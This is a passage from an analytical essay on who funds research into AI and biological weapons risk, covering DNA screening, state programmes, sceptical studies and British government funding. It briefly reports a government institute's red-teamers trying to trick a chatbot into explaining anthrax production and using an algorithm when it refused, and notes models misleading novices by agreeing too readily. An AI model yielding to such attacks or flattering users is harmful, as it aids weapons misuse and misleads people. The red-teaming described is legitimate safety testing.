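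NSCEB feared that American rules alone could push customers and sellers to countries without such rules. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases, so foreign companies will have to screen if they want to keep those customers. Their argument is persuasive for companies with many American customers but weak for those that sell only in their home country. It also applies better to the Cotton–Klobuchar bill than to the present policy, which leaves private buyers free to buy elsewhere.

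Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of sellers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants outsiders to remain unsure which sellers are lax, so that attackers can't seek them out. This secrecy is sensible for security, but it will make it harder for outsiders to check whether the funder has met its targets.

### What else the money could buy

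Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and she wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. Unlike screening, these would also help in a natural pandemic. Her view is some evidence that staff at a large grantee feel free to rank the funders' favoured remedy below others.

As a competitor for money, though, screening is very cheap. The grants named here come to about $13 million, even if all of SecureBio's money counts:

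$0.9m + $9.4m + $3m + $0.05m ≈ $13m

The corrected US federal biosecurity request for 2023 was $24.3 billion:

$13m ÷ $24,300m = 0.05%

This total excludes whatever Sentinel Bio, the Hopkins center and NTI spent on screening from their other funds, so the true figure could be several times larger, though still tiny compared with public health budgets. The Trump administration cut nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, according to Transformer, and no plausible shift in screening grants could have offset those cuts.

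Screening competes more directly with laboratory safety, because both need the same people. Esvelt welcomed the new policy but expects it to add greatly to the work of institutions' biosafety officers, who also have to prevent accidents. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. If neither the biosafety offices nor NIST gets more staff, screening will take some time away from other safety work, a problem similar to Lentzos's worry about experts' time.

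Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that recent advances in AI and biotechnology have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are improved. They still expect to fix this, but say Sentinel Bio would give screening lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio could then move money to its new programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens.

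## State biological weapons programmes

DNA screening does little against a government that can make its own DNA, and the trials with novices did not test what a government's scientists could do with AI. Open Philanthropy's grant records show that it has funded work on state programmes for years, so some critics are wrong to conclude from these limits that philanthropists ignored states. But very little of the work it funded on these programmes, or of anyone else's published work, examines what AI would add to them.

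### Lentzos's case for watching governments

In *Ignore Bill Gates*, published two years before her essay on Open Philanthropy, Lentzos (2017) objected to Gates's warnings that bioterrorists could kill tens of millions of people. She thought terrorists might conceivably make a viable pathogen, but not a weapon that could kill on that scale. Terrorists also tend to prefer proven weapons, she argued, and few had ever considered biological ones. She wanted attention to stay on national militaries and well-resourced, state-sponsored groups.

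In her account, states had held back because there was a strong norm against biological weapons, backed by the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and because armies saw little military use for them. She feared that both restraints would weaken. New techniques might make attacks more precise and harder to trace, and states were increasingly mixing open warfare with covert operations, where a small deniable attack could be useful. She proposed modernising the convention, improving investigations of suspected attacks, and making countries' defensive research more transparent.

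Her argument is stronger on who could build an advanced weapon than on who would use one, since states had mostly refrained from using them. She was criticising Gates and didn't mention AI, so her essay isn't evidence that funders of AI research neglected states, although the later complaint that they did rests on much the same reasoning.

### What the United States alleges

The Biological Weapons Convention has 190 member states but no system for monitoring or enforcing compliance, so outsiders depend heavily on what governments allege about one another. The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025), which covers 2024, reached these findings:

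| Country | Finding |
|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme and is violating the convention |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme and is violating the convention |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes |
| China | Has done research that raises concerns, and may not have eliminated its past programme |

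According to the assessment of China, the country is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. The assessment doesn't allege that China has used AI in this way.

The published evidence is limited. On Russia, the department cites incomplete declarations, continuing secrecy, and the renovation of a military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It says it may provide more information in classified form.

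Past suspicions have often been wrong. NTI (2024), in an essay collection called *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a study by the historian Seth Carus that found 44 countries under suspicion since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one:

18 ÷ 44 = 41%

A formal American finding presumably requires more evidence than a suspicion, so it should be wrong less often. But intelligence agencies have also missed real programmes. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War.

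### What AI could offer a state

A state's own virologists can already give the basic instruction that a novice might want from a chatbot. AI would matter to a state mainly if it made biological weapons more useful, quicker to develop or easier to hide.

Biological weapons are hard to control and can harm the attacker's own soldiers and population, which helps explain why states rarely use them. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AI-assisted design might in theory allow weapons with more precise effects. That would change states' incentives as well as their abilities. CNAS calls such capabilities speculative and warns that scientists may never solve some of the technical problems.

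AI might also save time by helping scientists work out why an experiment failed. CNAS worries mainly about this helping non-state attackers, but a state laboratory runs far more experiments, so small savings on each could add up. State scientists would still have to test their designs physically. Cross and Carus quote researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who call the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

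Concealment is harder to assess. According to Cross and Carus, weapons research looks almost the same as civilian research, so intelligence agencies watch for visible signs such as special munitions, dedicated military units and training exercises. Most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff and would have shown few of these signs. If AI let an even smaller team do the same work, there would be less to find. This inference is reasonable, but no one appears to have tested it publicly.

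AI could make it easier or harder to establish who carried out an attack. A state that can deny responsibility has less to fear from retaliation, and Lentzos expected advances in biology to make attackers harder to identify. But governments also hope to use AI to enforce the ban. Lentzos reports that in 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an AI initiative for monitoring compliance with the convention, in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The convention's meetings that year ended in procedural deadlock.

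### Few studies, with different backers

Few public studies examine what AI would mean for state programmes, and most are policy analyses without experiments. No published trial appears to have compared teams with a state's skills and resources working with and without AI. Anthropic's assessment of whether a model can replace rare specialists comes closer to this than the trials with novices do, but it depends largely on the judgement of a few experts.

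CNAS discusses states in some depth but considers large-scale state attacks unlikely in the near term. It ranks AI help for non-state attackers as the most pressing AI-related concern. Its summary does not name a funder.

Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, paid for NTI's collection of ten essays, which is mainly about states. In the only essay chiefly about AI, Alex John London examines claims that AI systems have "emergent abilities" that could upset the balance between states, and argues for more precise terms. In their introduction, Jaime Yassif and the collection's editor, Nathan Paxton, say they want to encourage a new research community because there is little rigorous discussion of how to make biological weapons unattractive to governments.

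Concern about global catastrophe doesn't by itself lead researchers to ignore governments. Yassif, the former Open Philanthropy programme officer behind the large Johns Hopkins grant, wrote an essay with Shayna Korol and Angela Kane about the danger of such a catastrophe. They focus on states, whose resources make them harder to stop than terrorists, and recommend greater transparency, better attribution and real penalties for violators.

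Cross and Carus, who declare no financial support for their study, are the most sceptical. They think a biological arms race is highly unlikely because states have found these weapons of little use, and new technology hasn't changed that. About two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. The State Department now names two offensive programmes, and adding Iran and China would make four.

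That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only detected programmes, and Cross and Carus themselves argue that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert ones. The historical record also can't settle the possibility that CNAS raises, because if states avoided biological weapons for being imprecise, their past restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with precise ones. Cross and Carus have a stronger case when they treat this possibility as unproven, since CNAS doesn't claim that such weapons exist.

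Their conclusion does not fully support either side of the funding dispute. They reject the idea that a deliberate pandemic is likely, which undercuts the main funders' priorities. But they are also less worried about AI and state programmes than a critic who calls the subject dangerously neglected would be. They worry more about assassinations, sabotage and attacks on economies, including crops and livestock.

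### The grants for work on states

Open Philanthropy's clearest support for work on state programmes went to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute. Good Ventures' *Council on Strategic Risks — Biological Weapons Prevention (March 2020)* (2020) describes a first grant for mentorship and ideas on preventing biological weapons. The next grant, in November 2020, was partly for "responding to the threat of bioweapons programs", according to Open Philanthropy. Later grants have broader purposes, as the entries in Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks* show:

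| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons prevention (March 2020) | $410,000 |
| Biological weapons prevention (November 2020) | $2,050,000 |
| Fellowships and policy work | $2,898,350 |
| Fellowship | $326,500 |
| Fellowship (2024) | $141,222 |
| Fellowships, policy and general operations | $6,530,000 |
| **Total** | **$12,356,072** |

The $6.53 million grant runs for three years and is the one most relevant to the claim that Open Philanthropy ignored states. But Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks — Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy, and General Operations* doesn't say how much of the money is for work on state programmes. Only the first two grants were expressly for preventing biological weapons:

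$0.41m + $2.05m = $2.46m

$2.46m ÷ $12.36m = 20%

The true share is probably above 20%, since a policy programme at a security institute is likely to deal with states some of the time. Even the full $12.4 million is less than a third of what the Johns Hopkins center received between 2016 and 2019.

Open Philanthropy has also funded work on the Biological Weapons Convention. Part of its early grant to NTI was for strengthening the treaty, and its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $43,484 for a 2024 retreat on the convention at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Open Philanthropy paid slightly more to make a journal issue on synthetic genomics free to read.

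Coefficient Giving's 2026 request for proposals lists states, terrorists and AI agents as possible users of biological weapons. But it adds that the funder's work in this category more commonly aims to stop AI from helping "malicious groups". The request's policy examples include detecting and disrupting bioterrorists. None is specifically about detecting or deterring a state programme, and the request doesn't mention the Biological Weapons Convention.

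Some of the other projects would still help against a state. Masks and air filters protect people from a pathogen no matter who released it. Coefficient Giving also wants tests of whether AI can help experts, and wants outside testers to check regularly whether a well-resourced group could get past AI companies' safeguards.

The request puts intelligence-gathering, including microbial forensics, which traces a pathogen to its source, outside its core priorities. Yassif and her co-authors regard such attribution as one of three main ways to deter states, so this choice particularly affects work on state programmes. Threats to agriculture are also outside the core. By contrast, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention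 must cover agriculture and equipment as well as AI.

These choices are consistent with a preference for preventing catastrophes. A funder with that preference will pay for masks against an engineered pandemic, whoever causes it, and give less attention to the poisoning of a dissident or the destruction of a harvest. If Cross and Carus are right about how states would use biological weapons, little money goes towards countering the most likely state attacks. The low priority given to microbial forensics fits this explanation less well, because forensics could also help to deter the worst attacks. Coefficient Giving may expect governments to pay for it, but the request gives no reason and says only that an outstanding proposal could still win funding.

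### Why AI researchers study other attackers

The simplest explanation is that AI researchers study what people are capable of, while the danger from states depends more on what governments want, which a benchmark of a model's virology knowledge can't measure. The introduction to NTI's collection makes a similar distinction. Limiting access to materials and knowledge can stop a small group, but a government can usually find another way to get them, so the collection concentrates on incentives.

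AI companies also have more control over ordinary users than over states. They can close a suspicious account or make a model refuse a request. But a government can run an open model on its own computers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most biological AI tools have openly available weights. The report also describes companies adding safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. Companies can still do some things to keep their best models from states, such as protecting the weights from theft, so research on states would be of some use to them.

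Trials with experts would be hard to run at a useful size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of expert teams complete a difficult task without AI and 70% complete it with AI. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 350 teams in each group

RAND's 2024 study had 12 main teams. Researchers could use fewer teams if they measured time saved instead of success or failure, but they still couldn't reproduce years of work in a government laboratory. They also can't lawfully build a real biological weapon. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* points out that prohibitions on testing limit what anyone can learn about AI's effect on biological weapons.

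Secrecy affects research on terrorists as well as states, which weakens it as an explanation. The same report says that key evidence about malicious actors is confidential. According to CNAS, Jeff Alstott, a former White House official who had moved to RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state attackers. Yet public research on novices flourished, because researchers can recruit students and test chatbots without access to intelligence. They can't study a government's intentions this way, so secrecy probably still holds back research on states more.

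Governments may also consider hostile states their own responsibility, but that doesn't explain why there has been so little research on biological weapons comparable to the research on nuclear deterrence. Only governments can take some measures, such as the sanctions that the State Department reports the United States imposed in 2024 on Russian institutes and companies linked to chemical and biological weapons. But governments are just as protective of their role in nuclear weapons, and Paxton and Yassif describe the research on nuclear deterrence as broad and deep, with contributions from universities and think tanks.

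None of these explanations depends on what philanthropists believe, but funders could still have influenced the research. A funder that wanted more research on states could have paid for historical studies, interviews with former weapons scientists or work on attribution, none of which requires a trial or an AI company's help.

### Unfunded, overlooked or secret

Philanthropists have funded work on state biological weapons programmes, though they may not have funded controlled trials of AI's value to those programmes. Coefficient Giving's interest in tests with experts could begin to change that, but experts working for a few hours or weeks would be a poor substitute for a state programme.

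Work on governments' intentions has received money but little attention in the debate about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, discusses competition between states at length but treats biological weapons mainly as a capability once limited to states that AI could give to terrorists. Specialists do read the work on states. Cross and Carus cite several essays from NTI's collection, but they still describe the prospect of a biological arms race as "little studied", which suggests that research on the subject is scarce as well as little publicised.

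Governments probably also pay for secret work on AI and state biological weapons programmes. The State Department's line about China suggests that American analysts have at least considered the subject, but outsiders can't tell whether they spent a few days on it or ran a large research programme. It is therefore unclear how much the gap in public research reflects a gap in what governments know.

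Some government-funded work is only partly public. In November 2025 SIPRI held a closed workshop on how AI and other new technologies could support the ban on biological weapons, as part of a project that the British Foreign Office funds. SIPRI publicly released *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* in March 2026.

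## Sceptical assessments and who paid for them

Michael Montague, who worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) with Open Philanthropy's support. The paper argued that lone attackers can't cause a biological catastrophe and that screening DNA orders does little to prevent one. 1a3orn accused the field that same year of ignoring it. If that accusation is right, sceptics could get money from Open Philanthropy but had trouble getting the field to consider their arguments.

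### Why Montague thinks knowledge isn't the barrier

Montague was responding to a 2020 article by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which divided a biological attack into steps from first idea to release. They argued that amateurs and disgruntled scientists make up most of the danger because there are so many of them, even though each is unlikely to succeed. They acknowledged that this might be wrong if one step were far harder than the rest, which Montague thinks is the case.

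Invented numbers show why a single hard step would matter so much. Suppose 50,000 amateurs each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, and ten large organisations each have a one-in-100 chance:

50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5 expected successes by amateurs

10 × 1/100 = 0.1 expected successes by organisations

The amateurs are five times as dangerous. Now add a step that one amateur in 10,000 gets through, compared with one organisation in ten:

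0.5 × 1/10,000 = 0.00005

0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01

The organisations are now 200 times as dangerous as the amateurs, and the total danger has fallen by more than 98%.

Montague thinks the hard step is finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread. In his view, an engineered agent could threaten civilisation only if it spread by itself, was unfamiliar to the people defending against it, and was developed through repeated rounds of design and testing, as with any new technology. How far a disease spreads depends largely on the people and surroundings it meets, and nobody can calculate that from the pathogen's genes. Laboratory tests are a poor guide because laboratories deliberately exclude those influences. A developer would need large, expensive trials after every design change, and intelligence agencies might notice them.

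He concludes that only someone who intends harm and has a lot of money could develop such an agent, which rules out lone attackers and accidents. States have the money, but he thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. He worries most about mid-sized organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, which might be able to pay for testing but small enough to escape notice. By contrast, the recent trials focus on novices, and Lentzos is concerned about governments.

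AI changes little in this model, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data. Montague compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of mathematical skill can solve without more information.

The numbers are the weakest part of Montague's argument. He gives no calculation for his claim that testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He also attributes at least 99% of an agent's spread to its environment, partly because humans have about a thousand times as many genes as the virus that causes COVID-19. But a simple thing can still have a large influence on a complex one. Montague himself contrasts COVID-19 with rabies, and the two have spread very differently among the same human population.

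Montague's argument also depends heavily on the agent being new. Scientists already know how familiar diseases spread, so the main obstacle he describes doesn't apply to them. Montague accepts this but expects familiar diseases to do less damage, because doctors would have vaccines, tests and experience. Soice and colleagues, who ran the classroom exercise at MIT, were worried about a case in between, in which scientists identify a new pandemic threat and others then misuse the finding. Montague thanks Kevin Esvelt, a member of that group, for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements".

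### Paid for, then disregarded

Montague states in his acknowledgements that grants from Open Philanthropy supported the work. He also thanks Sandberg, Nelson, Jonas Sandbrink and Gigi Gronvall, among others, for criticising many versions of the theory. Several of the people he disagreed with had therefore heard the argument before he published it.

Few others seem to have noticed the paper. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn reported finding no mention of it on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Future of Humanity Institute's own website. That was weak evidence of neglect, because Montague had posted the preprint in September 2023, less than three months earlier. No research paper appears to have cited it in the three years since, which is stronger evidence.

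Montague's answer to Sandberg and Nelson was probably overlooked because it was a theory without experiments, posted to an archive for the philosophy of science, where biosecurity researchers had little reason to look. Hostility to doubt probably wasn't the reason, since even *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review of December 2024, uses Sandberg and Nelson's chain but doesn't appear to cite his answer, although his conclusion would have supported its case.

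Open Philanthropy had paid for the paper, but its later choices were almost the opposite of what Montague advised. He wanted less emphasis on controlling access to biotechnology, including DNA screening, and more on intelligence-gathering and agriculture. He thought agriculture was where his reassuring argument was most likely to fail. Coefficient Giving's 2026 request for proposals ranked screening well above both intelligence-gathering and agriculture.

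The funder's staff may have had good reasons. One theoretical paper is not enough to reorder a programme worth $100 million a year, and they may expect governments to pay for intelligence. But the funder does not appear to have published a reply, and it would have been useful to know which step of the argument its staff reject. The Hopkins center campaigned for compulsory screening while one of its senior scholars was arguing that screening was nearly pointless, which is decent evidence that the center didn't require its staff to agree with its largest donor.

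### Five "myths" and an oral history

Academics and public bodies had questioned the threat from bioterrorists well before Open Philanthropy had a biosecurity programme. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, who worked at the European Union's disease-control agency, the University of Hamburg and Germany's Robert Koch Institute, re-examined it in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011). They thought there was good reason for concern, but they were writing when predictions were very confident. An American commission had judged that terrorists would very likely use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one, but no large biological attack occurred.

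In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) identified five "myths" in the debate over whether synthetic biology was "de-skilling" the field. Amateur biologists and iGEM, a student competition, had become the standard examples of the danger. The three researchers thought these fears rested on misleading assumptions about the science and the terrorists.

In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Lentzos, Jefferson and Marris also tried to explain why doubts like theirs had so little effect, drawing on years of attending meetings of scientists, diplomats and security officials. They used "uncomfortable knowledge" to mean facts that get in the way of an institution's aims. Promoters of synthetic biology had promised to make biology easy to engineer, and officials responsible for biosecurity needed a threat to manage, so neither group gained from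 dwelling on how hard the work still was. This explanation should make critics of philanthropy cautious, because it describes sceptics being disregarded before the main funder arrived.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the two best-known scholars of tacit knowledge in weapons programmes, took their evidence from history. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes an oral history for which she and a colleague interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, from technicians to managers, about production, testing and turning a pathogen into a weapon. She thinks analysts had borrowed their reasoning from nuclear weapons and treated access to technology as the main barrier, which led them to assume that biological weapons were easy to make. She concluded from the veterans' accounts that the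 real barrier is skill that is hard to pass on.

Such interviews can reveal failures that official records leave out. But they depend on decades-old memories and cover large state programmes, which may have had problems that a smaller group would never face.

### What the results since 2025 do to these arguments

If practical skill passes mainly between people who work side by side, chatbots should do well on written tests but give novices little help in the lab. The virology test and the Boston trial both fit that prediction. Transformer reports a similar pattern in exercises where Google and Anthropic asked people to plan biological threats with newer models. The models generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily.

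Other findings fit poorly with the tacit-knowledge scholars' view. SecureBio designed the virology test to probe hands-on troubleshooting, so at least some of that skill can be put into words. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they can't remember so many scattered facts without years of experience. Participants in Boston often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos can show hand movements that a written protocol leaves out, so people may now be able to learn from them some of what once required a teacher in the room.

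The barrier may also weaken without novices becoming more skilled. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation and the spread of biological tools could make specialised laboratory skills less of an obstacle, though it calls the evidence "limited and contested". Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that some skills are held collectively by a team remains untested, because everyone in the Boston trial worked alone.

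Montague thought modern methods had made building an organism comparatively easy, but few of the Boston novices managed all three core tasks, which were simpler than building an organism. His premise therefore seems to overstate how easy it is for novices, which strengthens his reassuring conclusion about them.

AI design tools challenge Montague's claim about AI more directly. In September 2025, scientists reported using AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses worked. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, called this "a step change" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. But Montague distinguished between making an organism that functions in a laboratory and knowing how it would spread outside one. The experiment concerned making a working organism, which he already thought was becoming easier.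 Nobody could ethically test his claim about spread on a disease that infects people, so it may remain a theory.

### Later doubters

Steph Batalis, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mainly questions priorities. Batalis warned in *AI and Biorisk* (2023) that looking only at AI could draw attention away from basic gaps in biosecurity. In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Batalis added that pathogens can already do harm without AI, so governments need measures that work whatever the source.

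Batalis also doubts that a lack of skill holds attackers back. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. She told the publication that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge prevents them. Having so few cases also makes that explanation hard to rule out, so her point is a reason for uncertainty more than for comfort.

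David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in the same article that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. But he also finds it very worrying that nobody knows how far away custom-made pandemic viruses are, and he suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of AI training data. In the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, Lalitha Sundaram calls for clear language about which kind of AI is being discussed, to counter a tendency to treat it as "near-magical".

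*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* went further and found that the evidence available in 2024 did not support popular concerns. It called for research on the whole chain of steps in an attack, not only on what a model knows. It also noted that few organisations had produced the evidence. Of the four studies it compared in which people used chatbots, three had involved the contractor Gryphon Scientific.

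Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI company, led the review, and one author worked at the French AI company Mistral. Both companies would benefit from a finding that their products are safe. Other authors came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which makes it harder to dismiss the review as an industry brief. The review relied partly on OpenAI's tests and soon became dated. *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out that OpenAI reversed its assessment within months. A version of the review still appeared in the proceedings of a leading conference on AI and society in 2025, according to the library record for *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

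The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access, and interprets this as a sign that the barriers are high. Esvelt, whose 2022 paper is one of the review's sources, saw a number of that size as alarming, and his paper warned of thousands of people being able to start pandemics.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025. The Defense Department had commissioned the study, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required. The committee concluded that AI tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but could not yet design a new virus. The AI-written bacterial viruses, reported about six months later, weakened that second conclusion, though a virus that infects bacteria is very different from one that infects people.

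David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" that effective altruists have published far too little evidence for their estimates of the chance that engineered pandemics could end humanity. That risk is the funders' main reason for caring about the subject. Results about novices and chatbots hardly affect his criticism, because an attacker could become far more capable with AI and still have no realistic chance of killing everyone.

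### Who paid for doubt

| Work | Date | Main doubt | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson and colleagues | 2014 | Biology is not becoming easy for terrorists | Unclear, but it predates Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants |
| Thorstad's series | 2022–2024 | Estimates of extinction risk lack evidence | No known payer |
| Montague | 2023 | Testing is a bigger barrier than knowledge | Open Philanthropy |
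| Batalis | 2023–2024 | A focus on AI may hide basic gaps | CSET, founded with Open Philanthropy's money |
| RAND's planning study | 2024 | Chatbots did not significantly improve attack plans | RAND's donors, probably including Open Philanthropy, and its own income |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | 2024 | Existing models posed no immediate risk | No known grant; led by Cohere's research arm |
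| National Academies | 2025 | AI tools could not yet design a new virus | US Defense Department |
| Cross and Carus | 2025 | A biological arms race is highly unlikely | No financial support |
| The Boston trial | 2026 | Chatbots gave novices no overall benefit | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation |

Funders worried about catastrophe supported three of these nine works or the organisations behind them, and probably a fourth. The claim that sceptics get no money is therefore wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley also contributed to NTI's 2024 essay collection, which Longview Philanthropy paid for. However, the nine works are not a random sample, and the table can't show how many sceptics applied for grants and were turned down.

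A subtler criticism is that funders get sceptical work only as a by-product. The table partly supports this. The teams at RAND and in Boston asked open questions and happened to find little effect, Batalis works at a centre with much wider interests, and Montague wrote a single paper. None of them had a lasting programme to look for faults in the case for concern about AI and biology.

People who study the danger do have such programmes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for a workshop and a report on AI and biology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Both belong to a series on AI and global risk that was due to end in an international summit (FAS, 2026). Participants in such a series can disagree, but its organisers start by assuming that there is a risk to discuss.

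Open Philanthropy commissioned at least one study that might have undercut its own priorities. The study estimated how many terrorist groups would pursue biological weapons over the next 30 years, and a low number would have weakened the case for concentrating on them. A researcher who had worked on it described it in a comment on *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023), and was still preparing a public version in December 2023. Publishing the estimate would help sceptics more than another general statement that the funder welcomes disagreement.

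### Few sceptics, or expensive proof

Defenders of the funders can attribute some of the shortage of sceptical work to a shortage of sceptics. Hardly anyone argues that AI will never be useful to an attacker. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, even a supporter of open models called that "ultimately a losing argument", because AI is getting better at helping with so many other things. But doubts about the threat from novices are common. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers, so a lack of willing experts doesn't explain why nearly every trial has studied beginners.

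The other reply is that it costs a lot to prove a negative. Suppose a sceptic wanted to show that fewer than one novice in 1,000 could complete some difficult task with a chatbot. If nobody in a trial succeeds, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is about three divided by the number of participants:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

The trial would need 3,000 novices, all of whom would have to fail. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people:

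$1.9m ÷ 153 ≈ $12,400 each

$12,400 × 3,000 ≈ $37m

A larger trial would probably cost less per person, but even half that sum would be hard to justify for a result that covers only one generation of models. Proving that something is possible can cost less, because a single success is enough. This difference would favour alarming findings even if every funder were neutral.

The cost of trials doesn't explain the shortage of cheaper work. Montague needed no laboratory, and 1a3orn checked a policy paper's citations without a grant. If we assume a historian costs $150,000 a year, the money spent on the Boston trial would pay for more than 12 years of work. That is enough for several studies of why past biological weapons programmes struggled or why most terrorists never pursued such weapons.

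Funders would gain little by hiring researchers to be sceptical, since those researchers would have as much reason to find grounds for doubt as others have to find danger. It would be better to let sceptics choose some of the research questions. Vogel's seat on the Boston trial's advisory board was a small step in this direction, but advising on a study gives a sceptic much less influence than deciding what to study.

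## What governments, AI companies and other foundations chose to fund

Governments, AI companies and general-purpose foundations also fund work on AI and biology, and few of them share effective altruism's view of the far future. Most of them asked the same question about chatbots as Coefficient Giving, but they often chose different remedies. Where they chose the same questions, Coefficient Giving's beliefs explain less of what the field studies. This inference is weaker if these funders got their staff, advice or tests from Coefficient Giving's grantees.

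### Britain

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has tested models for dangerous biological knowledge from early on. In May 2024 it reported that models answered more than 600 unpublished questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training. In December 2025 it reported that non-experts with a language model were far more likely to write a workable plan for a virology task than those with only the internet.

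The institute also attacks models' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm. Coefficient Giving asked for much the same work in its 2026 request for proposals.

The newer AI Biosecurity Lab will instead use AI for defence. According to the Cabinet Office, its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The government has accepted the funders' premise, giving as one reason for the lab that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", but the lab's initial tasks don't include testing that premise by measuring how much AI helps an attacker.

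The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will collaborate on research. The lab will be an independent non-profit. As Stan noted, the announcement didn't name a director, site or start date, or give the number of years over which the £100 million would be spent.

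Both of the lab's first tasks overlap with areas that Coefficient Giving's request had put outside its core priorities. One of the lab's partners, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, works in agriculture, another area the request had put outside those priorities. A government that was simply following this funder would probably have chosen masks, air filters and tests of AI models first.

The contrast is weaker for detection, which Coefficient Giving had hoped governments would pay for. The British government also wants philanthropists to contribute to the lab, so Coefficient Giving could still help fund it.

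The sums are now large enough to matter. According to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, the same package includes £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Leaving out the institute, which covers much more than biology, and using the article's exchange rate:

£100m + £65m = £165m ≈ $221m

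$221m ÷ $260m = 85%

The funding promised in one British announcement equals about 85% of the total for all the grants listed on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page, though it may take years to arrive.

Britain's older biosecurity work is broader still. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons as one of several achievements since the 2023 national strategy. Others include a network of forensic laboratories to improve deterrence and attribution, a plan against antibiotic resistance, and genetic sequencing in hospitals. Attribution and antibiotic resistance would matter to a health or defence ministry even without a threat to civilisation. The competition offers up to £2 million for ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against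 biological threats*.

### The United States

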